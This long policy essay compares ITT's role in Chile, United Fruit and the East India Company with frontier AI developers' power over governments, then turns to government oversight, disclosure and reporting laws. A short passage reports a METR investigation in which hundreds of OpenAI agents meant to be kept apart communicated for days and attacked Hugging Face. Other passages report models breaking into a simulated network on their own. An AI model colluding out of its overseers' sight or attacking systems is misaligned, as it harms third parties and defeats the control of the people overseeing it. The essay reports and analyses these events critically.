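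On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew Allende, who died during the attack. The Church Committee's staff found no evidence that the United States was directly involved. But they thought it had "probably" given Chilean officers the impression that it would not mind a coup, through the 1970 attempt, its general hostility to Allende and its contacts with the officers. The CIA knew about the plot for months before the coup. It had been watching for plots in the armed forces since 1969, and in December 1971 it had given an officer a forged letter meant to turn the army against Allende. When its Santiago station suggested using its contacts with officers to bring about a coup, headquarters refused because the 40 Committee had not approved one.

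ITT wanted Allende gone, but the coup would very likely have happened without the company. The Church Committee's staff do not connect ITT with the coup, and according to Warren, the CIA had only irregular contact with the company after Allende took office. A share-price study by Dube and colleagues found large gains for United Fruit but no clear gain for the companies with property in Chile. Chile's commanders also had their own reasons to oppose Allende. In 1964 they offered to stage a coup if he won that year's election, and the CIA told them that the United States was "absolutely opposed".

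The new military government, under General Augusto Pinochet, banned political parties and jailed its opponents. In October 1975 United Nations investigators listed eleven centres where they said interrogators used methods amounting to torture.

### The hearings of 1973

The Senate responded to Anderson's columns by setting up a subcommittee on multinational corporations, also under Church. It questioned ITT's executives in public in March and April 1973, while Allende was still in power. The Harvard Crimson's *The Discreet Lies of ITT* quotes the subcommittee's finding that ITT had tried to "engage the CIA in a plan covertly to manipulate the outcome" of the election. No foreign government could have summoned Geneen and McCone to testify, and Guatemala had no comparable hearing while Arbenz was in office.

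The subcommittee did not discover the payments to Allende's opponents. ITT's witnesses testified that the CIA had rejected the company's offers and that ITT had spent money only on promoting housing and agriculture. Gerrity said he knew of no money offered to Allende's opponents. Helms told the senators that the CIA had not paid Allende's opponents either. The payments became public two years later, when the Church Committee obtained the CIA's files.

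There is fairly good evidence that ITT and the CIA discussed their testimony in advance. Curry's sources, who were anonymous and close to the prosecution, said the CIA had advised Gerrity and his colleague Robert Berrellez and was in continuous contact with ITT before the hearings. Hanke's memorandum is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, for the CIA's own use. In it, Hendrix reports that Raymond Brittenham, a senior vice president of ITT, had been to Washington to discuss with the agency what each side might tell the Senate. Hendrix had heard this secondhand, but Hanke adds that he preferred not to confirm to Hendrix that the contact "had in fact taken place", so he evidently knew it had. The memorandum doesn't show that anyone agreed to lie.

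Hendrix also told Hanke about three documents that would prove ITT had paid for political activities in Chile. ITT had hoped to hand them to the CIA for safekeeping. ITT could not destroy them, because at least four young lawyers in its New York office had read them. When the company's chief lawyer tried to transfer one of the four, the man threatened to "blow the whistle". Meanwhile, ITT's lawyers were deleting names from about 500 documents before giving them to the Senate. Hendrix did not know whether the three documents would be among these, but he thought deleting the names could not hide what the payments were for.

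The senators depended on ITT and the CIA to tell them what had happened. Parliament had been better placed in 1695, because the Commons had the East India Company's account books and no government agency was helping the Company to explain them. The CIA also had a reason to keep quiet when ITT's witnesses misled the Senate. As the Church Committee's staff pointed out, correcting a company's false testimony might reveal the agency's own sources and operations.

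By the end of 1977 the Foreign Relations Committee had dissolved the subcommittee and given it a new name and subject, foreign economic policy, according to a timeline from Corporate Compliance Insights. Blum says that after the coup he apologised to Chilean diplomats in Washington for not exposing more. By his account, they replied that Chile should have held those hearings itself but had been counting on the Americans to do it.

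### Prosecutors and state secrets

The false testimony led to criminal cases, and the CIA's involvement made them very hard to win. Helms argued that he had sworn an oath to protect intelligence secrets, and he threatened to disclose some in his defence. In 1977 prosecutors let him plead no contest to misdemeanour charges. He received a suspended two-year sentence and a $2,000 fine, which former colleagues paid. Hendrix made a deal with prosecutors to testify against the others.

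In March 1978 the Justice Department charged Gerrity and Berrellez with perjury and obstruction, hours before the five-year time limit ran out. The department indicated that it would not charge Geneen. *Two I.T.T. Officials Are Accused by U.S. of Perjury on Chile* (The New York Times, 1978) reports that a former subcommittee staff member said Geneen's testimony might deserve a prize for fiction.

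*2 ITT Executives Face Trial for Lying in '73 Chile Probe* reports that the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, had met the attorney general a few days earlier to raise concerns about secrecy. In *2 ITT Aides Charged in Chile Probe*, Senator Joe Biden, who had criticised the handling of Helms's case, called the charges a sign that the Justice Department would no longer "throw up its hands" when a case involved national security.

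By August, the Justice Department had already dropped three of its six charges against Gerrity to protect intelligence interests, the Washington Star reported in *3 Charges Dropped Against ITT Executive* (1978).

Berrellez's trial began in October 1978. His lawyer, Patrick Wall, said he had evidence that CIA officers, on higher orders, had persuaded Berrellez to lie. *The Berrellez Case* (Kaplan and Rothenberg, 1979) describes transcripts of a closed hearing at which prosecutors asked the judge to limit what Wall could raise. *Bring Out CIA Data or Drop Case, U.S. Told* reports that prosecutors also got permission to remove three acts from the conspiracy charge, including a meeting with Hernán Cubillos, a former newspaper executive who was by then Chile's foreign minister. The judge refused to protect the government's secrets at the expense of the defence. He dismissed the jury and gave prosecutors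 a deadline, and they dropped the charges in February 1979.

No jury decided whether Gerrity or Berrellez had lied, or whether the CIA had encouraged them to. Prosecutors rejected Wall's account and maintained that everyone involved had acted "for their own purposes". The outcome set a poor precedent. A company that had worked with the CIA was now safer from prosecution than one that had acted alone, because its executives could threaten to reveal what the CIA had done.

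Other companies noticed. According to Curry, a former Lockheed executive facing a bribery investigation said that the CIA had often gone along with what he did, and Boeing's lawyers argued that the company had sometimes paid commissions to foreign officials under US guidance. In 1980 Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets judges decide before a trial which secrets the defence may use and lets the government offer summaries instead. The act directly addressed the problem in Berrellez's case but came too late to affect it.

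### A ban on offers, and the insurance

Church also tried to outlaw what ITT had done. His bill, S. 2239, dealt with private money for government operations to influence foreign elections. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended it in a July 1973 report, *Prohibition of intervention in foreign political affairs*.

George Cary, the CIA's legislative counsel, wrote in *S. 2239* (1974), a letter to the White House budget office, that the bill would not affect the agency's operations because it had refused ITT's offer and did not accept or ask for private money. He was more worried that comments by the State and Justice Departments might prompt the House of Representatives to widen the bill, and he asked the budget office to have the Justice Department tone its comments down. The House never passed the bill.

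The bill might not have achieved much if it had passed. The CIA had been turning down offers like ITT's since 1964, though no law required it to. The money that reached Chile in 1970 was ITT's own, sent through channels the CIA had approved. On Cary's reading, the bill did not cover CIA advice of that kind.

A second bill concerned the insurance on which Geneen had based his argument, which by then was sold by a federal agency, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC). Church's subcommittee had asked whether this gave the United States a reason to intervene on behalf of insured firms. The bill would have moved the business to private insurers, as Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 630* describes. Voteview's record of the final vote shows that the Senate passed it 56 to 35 in February 1974. This was perhaps the best-targeted of the reforms, because it would have removed a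 cause of intervention instead of punishing intervention afterwards. But private insurers never took over the business, and OPIC went on insuring American firms until a new federal agency replaced it in 2019.

### The Hughes–Ryan Act

The Hughes–Ryan Act of December 1974 was the first reform to change the CIA's legal position. It allowed the agency to spend money on a covert operation only if the president found the operation important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees of Congress. The Church Committee's staff found that the CIA's earlier briefings to Congress on Chile had often been incomplete and often came after the event. The staff expected the new law to make it "impossible" for the agency to run a major project without telling Congress.

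The Act would clearly have applied to the coup attempt of 1970, which Nixon had hidden from Congress and nearly all of the 40 Committee. It might not have covered the CIA's help to ITT, since the agency gave mostly advice and the money was private. The CIA also decided for itself which projects were sensitive enough to need the 40 Committee's approval. Because the Act regulated only the government, ITT could still have paid Alessandri without telling anyone.

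Later events suggest that the Act changed how presidents behaved, though not reliably. In 1975 President Ford's administration told congressional committees about its covert aid to two sides in Angola's civil war, and Congress cut off the money, which it had no chance to do over Chile. Ten years later President Reagan's administration sold weapons to Iran and, despite the reporting rules, kept this from the committees for months, until Congress found out from the press, as it had about ITT.

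### The law against foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act came closest to regulating companies themselves. Other scandals, including United Brands' bribe in Honduras and Lockheed's payments to foreign officials, contributed at least as much to its passage as ITT did. The Act made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, parties or candidates to win or keep business, and it required companies listed on American stock exchanges to keep accurate accounts.

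Church's own bill would have gone further by making companies file a yearly statement of their foreign payments, listing each payment's recipient, its purpose and whether it was legal where they made it, according to a summary of the competing bills from the SEC Historical Society (1976). In 1976 the Senate voted 86 to 0 for a compromise from Senator William Proxmire and rejected a late amendment from Church by 58 votes to 29, according to a timeline from Corporate Compliance Insights. President Carter signed the final Act on 19 December 1977.

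The Act might not have caught ITT. Because it covers candidates, prosecutors could have argued that the company paid Alessandri to protect its telephone business. ITT could have replied that it was supporting a man who already agreed with it, not buying a favour. The accounting rules might have been more useful, since the company would have had to record $350,000 in political payments without disguising them. A yearly statement naming the recipients would have been even harder to get around, but Congress left out that part of Church's approach.

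Evidence that companies now behave better is hard to find. Prosecutors rarely used the Act in its first twenty-five years and used it much more often after that, but the increase could reflect more bribery, more effort to find it, or both. No later scandal involving an American company and the CIA has closely resembled ITT's, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because the public learned about ITT only through a leak, and the Senate found the payments only when it obtained the CIA's files.

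Enforcement also depends on who is president. In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that stopped new investigations under the Act for 180 days, on the grounds that aggressive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed work in June under new guidelines, which require prosecutors to consider whether a bribe denied identifiable American companies a fair chance to compete. ITT's money for Alessandri would probably be a low priority by that standard, because no American competitor lost a contract as a result.

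## The comparison with AI developers and its weak points

Writers who compare AI developers with an older firm usually choose the East India Company, which is the most alarming precedent but may not be the closest. The Company had its own army, whereas United Fruit and ITT relied on the US government to act for them. In 2025 and 2026 the comparison appeared in work on space policy, machine learning, international law and global health, and in Dalrymple's essay on how Parliament dismantled the Company.

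### What the published comparisons rest on

Marcuzzi and Terzi make the most careful case, but it is mostly about SpaceX. They use a distinction between relational and structural power drawn by Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. Relational power is the ability to make others act against their preferences, which is roughly what coercing a state involves. Structural power is the ability to set the conditions in which everyone else must act, and Strange looked for it in security, production, finance and knowledge. Marcuzzi and Terzi think SpaceX has it in all four. The company controls most access to orbit, learns from more launches than anyone else, runs satellite networks that armies depend on, and attracts the investment to extend its lead.

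According to the paper, SpaceX launched less than 10 percent of the mass that the world sent to orbit in 2014 and close to 80 percent in 2025. The East India Company, by comparison, had only about a third of Europe's trade with Asia in 1780. But market share shows how much customers depend on a firm, not what the firm has made a government do. The paper's best evidence of coercion is a quarrel in June 2025. President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. Each man could plainly have hurt the other, but it is hard to say that either coerced the other.

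Marcuzzi and Terzi discuss AI in a single sentence, writing that the same dynamics "potentially" apply to it and citing their own 2019 article. Some of the conditions they describe do hold for AI. American and Chinese leaders treat it as a race, and a government in a race is reluctant to slow down its own leading firm. But no AI developer has a near-monopoly like SpaceX's. AI developers also fit easily into all four of Strange's areas, but so do very large banks and Google's search business, so the fit does little to predict which firms will coerce a government.

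*The Invisible Charter*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, claims that frontier developers are repeating the Company's path from trade to government "at the speed of an HTTP request". It proposes a mechanism called the "Dependency Erosion Pipeline", in which a country comes to rely on a developer's models, the developer begins to set norms there, and the country loses its "cognitive sovereignty", which seems to mean control over how its own institutions think and decide. The abstract names no country that has been through this sequence and gives no way to measure how far along a country is.

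The history doesn't support the proposed path from dependence to company rule very well either. The Company took Bengal by conspiring with one of the nawab's commanders and then winning two battles, not because Bengal's government had come to depend on what it sold. Guatemala, where United Fruit controlled the main railway and most of the shipping, would be a much better precedent for a country that depends on a foreign firm's infrastructure.

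Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, mention the Company only in passing. Their complaint is that people describe states and AI firms as opponents when each often strengthens the other. They set out four possibilities, with an example of each:

- A firm weakens a state. Russia used Meta's platforms to interfere in the American election of 2016.
- A state weakens firms. The European Union passed its AI Act and strict rules for large online platforms, with fines of up to 6 percent of turnover.
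- A firm strengthens a state. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, censors discussion of the Tiananmen Square protests, and its models reportedly help with state surveillance.
- A state strengthens firms. In 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and others to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

Singh and Reuel admit that they have no measure of how much power shifted in any of these cases, and that they often cannot tell whether a firm meant to weaken a state. This makes Meta an awkward choice, since it was Russia that tried to influence the election. Their scheme is still a useful corrective to comparisons that cover only the struggle between the East India Company and the British state. The two spent much of their history strengthening each other through loans, charters and shared wars against France.

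Simon Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on books about technology and world order, likens the power of today's technology giants to that of the Company in the early nineteenth century, when he says it controlled half of global trade. That figure is surely too high, since the Company never had all of Europe's trade with Asia, which was only part of world trade. He concedes that the modern firms may lack the Company's economic and military power, and bases the comparison on their cultural and political influence. His most useful evidence is that although much of the research underlying AI began in publicly funded universities, by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked.

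### The trouble with notorious cases

The East India Company, United Fruit and ITT are famous because of what they did, or tried to do, to governments. Their cases can show how companies coerce governments, but not how likely a company is to try or to succeed. To estimate those odds, a researcher would have to list large firms with a lot at stake in some country's policies, then count how many tried to coerce its government and how many succeeded. None of the comparisons with AI starts from such a list. Even the share-price study by Dube and colleagues, which is the most systematic evidence on the American firms, starts with coups that the CIA had attempted.

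The choice of industry matters too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and Curtis, 2026) compares AI with oil. It focuses on companies that sell "sovereign" data centres and language models to governments, because the seller can then influence what sovereignty means. Oil also supplies a different set of precedents, which support conflicting predictions about AI. Mexico took over American oil companies in 1938, and Saudi Arabia had bought out the American owners of its national oil company, Aramco, by 1980. In Iran, though, the CIA helped to overthrow a government that had seized a British company's oilfields.

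Phillips and Sharman complain of a similar problem in histories of the chartered companies, most of which follow one company and treat the others as background. Two of those others, the Dutch East India Company (VOC) and the Hudson's Bay Company, make good contrasts because they had similar legal powers but ended quite differently.

The VOC shows that the English company was not an anomaly. By the late eighteenth century its governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. The VOC also worked against its own government's diplomacy. Marcuzzi and Terzi describe how it tried to undermine a reconciliation with Portugal and for decades resisted a settlement with England over the VOC's killing of English company employees at Ambon, in what is now Indonesia. Reformers failed to restrain it. But for most of the eighteenth century the VOC spent more on governing its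 territory than it earned from trade, and it was effectively bankrupt when the Dutch state nationalised it in 1795.

The Hudson's Bay Company had a charter as generous as any other company's and a home government that probably knew little about its trade, but it never conquered a territory like Bengal. It depended almost entirely on indigenous suppliers for its furs, and it did better through diplomacy than through war. By 1870 it had given up its powers of government in return for payment, after politicians in Canada and London decided that it could not stop the United States from taking its territory.

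So a firm can have broad legal powers and a large information advantage without becoming a conqueror. In Bengal, the East India Company found a rich tax base, a crumbling empire and a French rival that might take control first, while the fur country had much less to seize. The comparison covers only three companies, all successful enough to be remembered, but it suggests that a firm's situation matters at least as much as its powers.

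Phillips and Sharman give two reasons why company-states died out. Ruling and defending large territories came to cost more than trade brought in. European states also became able to do the work themselves, with salaried officials recruited by examination and armed forces that could operate worldwide. In the late nineteenth century several governments tried to revive the model in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, sometimes copying the old charters word for word. The new companies either folded within a few years or kept going at a loss.

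On this account, a company-state can exist only if its home state is too weak to do without it. The US government is generally strong, but it buys frontier models from private firms instead of training its own. The comparison therefore works better for things a government cannot make for itself than for sovereign powers.

### Force without an army

Unlike the East India Company, AI developers have no army and no territory. States draw their authority from democratic legitimacy, territory and coercive power. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of corporate authority over AI's future, states that "none of these apply to OpenAI or Anthropic".

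That would have settled the question of force a few years ago, but the answer is less clear now that some models can break into computer networks by themselves. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for a model to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model had first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

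Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the network to hold for much longer.

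The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict public users. The result does not show that either model could get into a government ministry with alert defenders.

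It does show that a private company has a system that can break into a fairly secure network on its own for a few hundred dollars. The missing safeguards matter less for OpenAI than for a member of the public, because OpenAI controls the safeguards and could switch them off for itself.

A developer with this ability would still be far from able to coerce a state. OpenAI's staff would have to commit serious crimes from offices that their own government can search, and the target could retaliate. It is easier to imagine a home state using a developer's models against another country for its own reasons. The developer would then be closer to United Fruit in 1954, when the US government supplied the planes and the money, except that the developer would also have supplied the weapon.

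### A home state within reach

Distance protected the Company's men in India from their superiors in London. An American court could serve an order on OpenAI or Anthropic within a day, and most of what the developers need, including their offices, bank accounts, data centres and electricity, is within some government's reach. Singh and Reuel list ways a state could use that reach, such as restricting a firm's access to chips or requiring outside safety tests before it can continue developing a model.

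In *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign*, Caplan and Mateen expect AI firms to evade oversight by moving data and software between jurisdictions through complicated corporate structures. This is plausible for data and software, but much less so for training frontier models, which takes huge buildings full of specialised chips that a company could hardly move in secret.

Jurisdiction only helps if a government chooses to use it. William III did not dissolve the East India Company when the Commons asked him to. Trump had full authority over American developers in 2025 and used it to remove restrictions. This fits Marcuzzi and Terzi's argument that a government competing with a rival power has little reason to restrain its own champion.

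Host states are in a much weaker position, as Guatemala was after the United States decided to remove its government. The European Union is rich enough to threaten large fines, but most countries are not. Caplan and Mateen give the example of Rwanda, where the Horizon 1000 initiative aims to bring AI into health care. They warn that a health system adopting a frontier model for triage or diagnosis comes to depend on a supply chain it does not control and cannot reproduce.

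### Several close rivals

No AI developer has a position like SpaceX's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all train models at or near the frontier, and Chinese developers have sometimes come close. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models at a fraction of the cost. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had narrowed the gap with the best models in hacking ability from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured in 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not keep up with the jumps that followed. Even so, a government that falls out with one developer can turn to another, or run an open model and accept being some months behind, whereas Guatemala had only one railway to the Atlantic.

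Rivals can merge, as the two East India companies did in 1709, and Caplan and Mateen think the AI firms are already less separate than they look. Nvidia supplies between 80 and 90 percent of the chips used to train advanced models. Chipmakers, cloud companies and developers also own stakes in one another and have promised to buy each other's services, in arrangements that analysts value at more than $800 billion. These ties could make the firms act together when a law threatens all of them, but are less likely to stop one developer from taking a government contract that another has lost.

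Rivalry between developers does not reduce the danger from the models themselves, though. If several of them can build a system that breaks into networks, more people have to be trusted with it.

### The opposite prediction

Some people expect governments to dominate AI developers or take them over. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI sovereignty paradox at home and abroad* states the underlying principle that Americans have given the state "an effective monopoly on violence" and that only the democratic process should decide how to use it. The paper responds to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which raised the question of whether a private firm or the government should decide what the military does with an AI model.

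In 2021, the political scientist Ian Bremmer described some technology leaders as hoping to make governments obsolete. He now argues, in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question*, that AI cannot grow without state support, and that the same leaders have therefore turned from escaping the state to trying to capture it. If he is right that firms need the state this much, a determined government should be able to set the terms, but a government the firms had captured would not want to.

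This prediction has a good deal of historical support. The kings of France, Portugal and Denmark controlled their trading companies from the start. The Danish company, founded in 1616, had too little capital and soon depended almost completely on the king. The Dutch and British states eventually took over their companies' territories. Among AI developers, DeepSeek is already required by China to make its output fit "core socialist values". *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, describes Washington "pulling the plug" on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and a model returning in July with the government involved. One blog post is thin evidence for such a drastic step. If it is accurate, the US government asserted control over an AI developer within weeks, a process that took Parliament decades with the East India Company.

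A formal takeover would be harder than this record suggests. If a government seized a developer, its investors and researchers might leave, much as investors stayed away from the French kings' companies. By 1858 the British government could take over a working army and administration in India, but an AI developer has to keep building new models to remain useful. A government might get most of what it wanted more easily through contracts and orders.

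The US government still looks more likely to dominate its own developers than to give way to anything like company rule. Swati Srivastava, who studied the Company's minutes, and Justin Bullock take a middle position in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024). They expect technology companies to both cooperate and clash with states rather than replace them.

State control would not necessarily make anyone safer. A government that controlled a frontier developer could use it against domestic opponents, and critics of Fox's India bill had a similar fear. Other countries would have even less protection. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) treats the firms and Washington as a single quarrelling coalition that can already subdue nearly every country that relies on their technology. That is probably too strong, since the European Union freely regulates American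 firms. But countries that rely on American models have no vote in Washington, just as Indians had no vote in London after 1858.

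## What AI developers know that governments do not

The US government has a great deal of power over American AI developers, but it can use that power well only if it knows what they are doing. In the 1760s most British politicians knew too little about India to control the East India Company. Officials today may not know what a developer's unreleased models can do, or how its staff use them. The developer itself may not know some important things about its systems, so it cannot tell the government about them.

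### Unreleased models

A developer is usually the first to learn what a new model can do, because it has the model first. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which the company had set itself. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities at first. Three months after OpenAI's statement, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own results, in which the model broke into the institute's hardest simulated network.

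OpenAI deserves credit for making this announcement while preparing to sell shares to the public, when it had some reason to play down the danger. But developers have an incentive to understate danger, because they can sell a model more widely if they rate it as safe. No rule penalises them for this in the way that Decree 900 penalised United Fruit for understating the value of its land.

Outsiders usually see a model only when the developer releases it. The developer can use the model to write software, do research or help build the next model before releasing it, and sometimes without ever releasing it. A government that tests only models about to go on sale will miss much of this use.

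*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) warns businesses that only the AI companies know exactly what data they use for training, so a customer could hardly tell if a developer broke a promise not to train on the customer's files. A ministry that buys the same service would be in much the same position.

### What developers don't know about their own agents

The East India Company's directors had to rely on distant employees with interests of their own. AI developers also delegate work to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes how hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated for days and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that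 it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The agents were running on computers that OpenAI controlled, so distance does not explain this failure. OpenAI could also stop an agent far more quickly than the directors could dismiss a council in Bengal, but it first had to notice what the agents were doing.

An agent's behaviour is also harder to explain than a Company servant's. The directors knew that their employees in India wanted to get rich. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents and to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A government that demanded an explanation the day after an incident might therefore get an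 honest but wrong answer.

Ministers had a similar problem after the Regulating Act. They could now read the letters from India, but the letters contained only what the Company's employees chose to write.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments on the internet private. The companies wrote in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026).

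The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the companies propose moving to algorithms that rest on different mathematics. The US government already has such algorithms, known as post-quantum standards, which it adopted in case somebody builds a quantum computer that can break the older ones. The companies wrote that their findings do not affect these standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They brought their own switch to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

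Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptography findings first, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings break any algorithm completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind it (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

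Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on the digital signature scheme HAWK and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers did not consider the attack practical. The companies therefore seem to have kept quiet in December because the algorithms were in use, which is a fairly good reason.

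The secrecy still left people outside government guessing. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had issued a warning on 2 December. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's published research that same day. The next day, a British official said the secret discovery was a separate matter.

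*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts tried to work out what had not been disclosed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had flagged and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are in common use. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one of these curves was broken, in the technical sense cryptographers use. Soghoian understands that the people who know what was discovered have promised to keep it secret and risk losing access to further information if they talk.

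### Did the government depend on the companies' goodwill?

The companies' reports did reach people who could use them. Three days before the joint statement, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agency also told them to find and remove several older encryption methods.

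On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Parliament took years to examine the Company's rule in Bengal, whereas two governments were willing to judge difficult mathematics within days of the first public warning, though they may have had the details for much longer.

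But the companies seem to have reported the weaknesses voluntarily. When the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, called on them to act responsibly, he appealed to what they had "committed" to in the White House Accord (quoted in Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*). The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Clayton cited no law requiring the companies to report the weaknesses.

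Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly". The public cannot check this, because the companies withheld the dates. The government presumably knows when it received the reports, but it may have only the companies' word for when they found the weaknesses. American agencies also relied on the companies when judging the danger. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that they had made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies".

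Reporting the weaknesses also took fairly little goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same cryptography as everyone else, so they had their own reasons to want it replaced. Each also had a rival capable of finding a weakness, so neither could count on keeping one secret. A developer would have much less reason to report a discovery that only it had made and that might delay a profitable product. The events of December therefore show that the government can act on a warning, but not that it would have learned of the weaknesses if the companies had kept quiet.

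The NSA may already have known. Soghoian raises the question and says only people with access to classified information can answer it. If the agency did know, the companies had no advantage over the government here, and only the public did not know. Whitehouse called the discovery "new," which suggests the NSA did not know, but his agency had learned of it from its American partner, and the NSA does not have to tell Britain everything it knows.

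The arrangement also shares some faults with the Senate's ITT inquiry, which depended on ITT and the CIA for its facts. In 2026 the companies and the government decided together what the public would hear. They had a better reason for secrecy than ITT did, since publishing the methods could help attackers. But that secrecy would also conceal a late report by the companies or a bad decision by the NSA.

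Other countries depended on the US government as well as on the companies. Britain received the information through classified channels. When reporters asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery, he said that was a question "for NSA". A government less close to American intelligence may well have learned of the discovery from the press.

### What governments can test for themselves

Governments can also examine models directly. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, does most of this work. Its agreements with developers are voluntary and focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that every major American developer takes part, and that CAISI had completed more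 than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. Developers sometimes reduce a model's safeguards for these tests so that CAISI can see what the model would do without them.

An executive order of June 2026 expanded the NSA's role. The agency runs a classified process to decide which models are advanced enough for the order to cover. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners" (Roll Call, 2026). This access too is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to license models or to require approval before release. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), thinks companies could in practice come to feel obliged to follow the process.

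Thirty days is a short time. By then the developer may have been using the model for months, and it will usually know better than the testers where to look for problems. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how thorough the government's tests are. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

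Britain's AI Security Institute has also relied on developers' voluntary cooperation since the government set it up in 2023. It can publish results that embarrass a company, and its tests of models' hacking ability might have done so. But it needs the company's help to test a model with the safeguards off, and the company could withdraw that help.

### What the law makes developers report

In June 2026, American federal law gave the government no power to require such reviews, as SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* explained. The Trump administration had asked Congress in March to override state AI laws, but Congress had not yet done so. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to disclose some of what they know.

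California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model they release. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

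The Act is unusual in covering models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from such use. But the developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary itself, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is very little for a company of this size. The Act defines incidents as events such as injuries from a stolen model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, so it would probably not have required Anthropic or OpenAI to report a discovery in mathematics.

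New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is broadly similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

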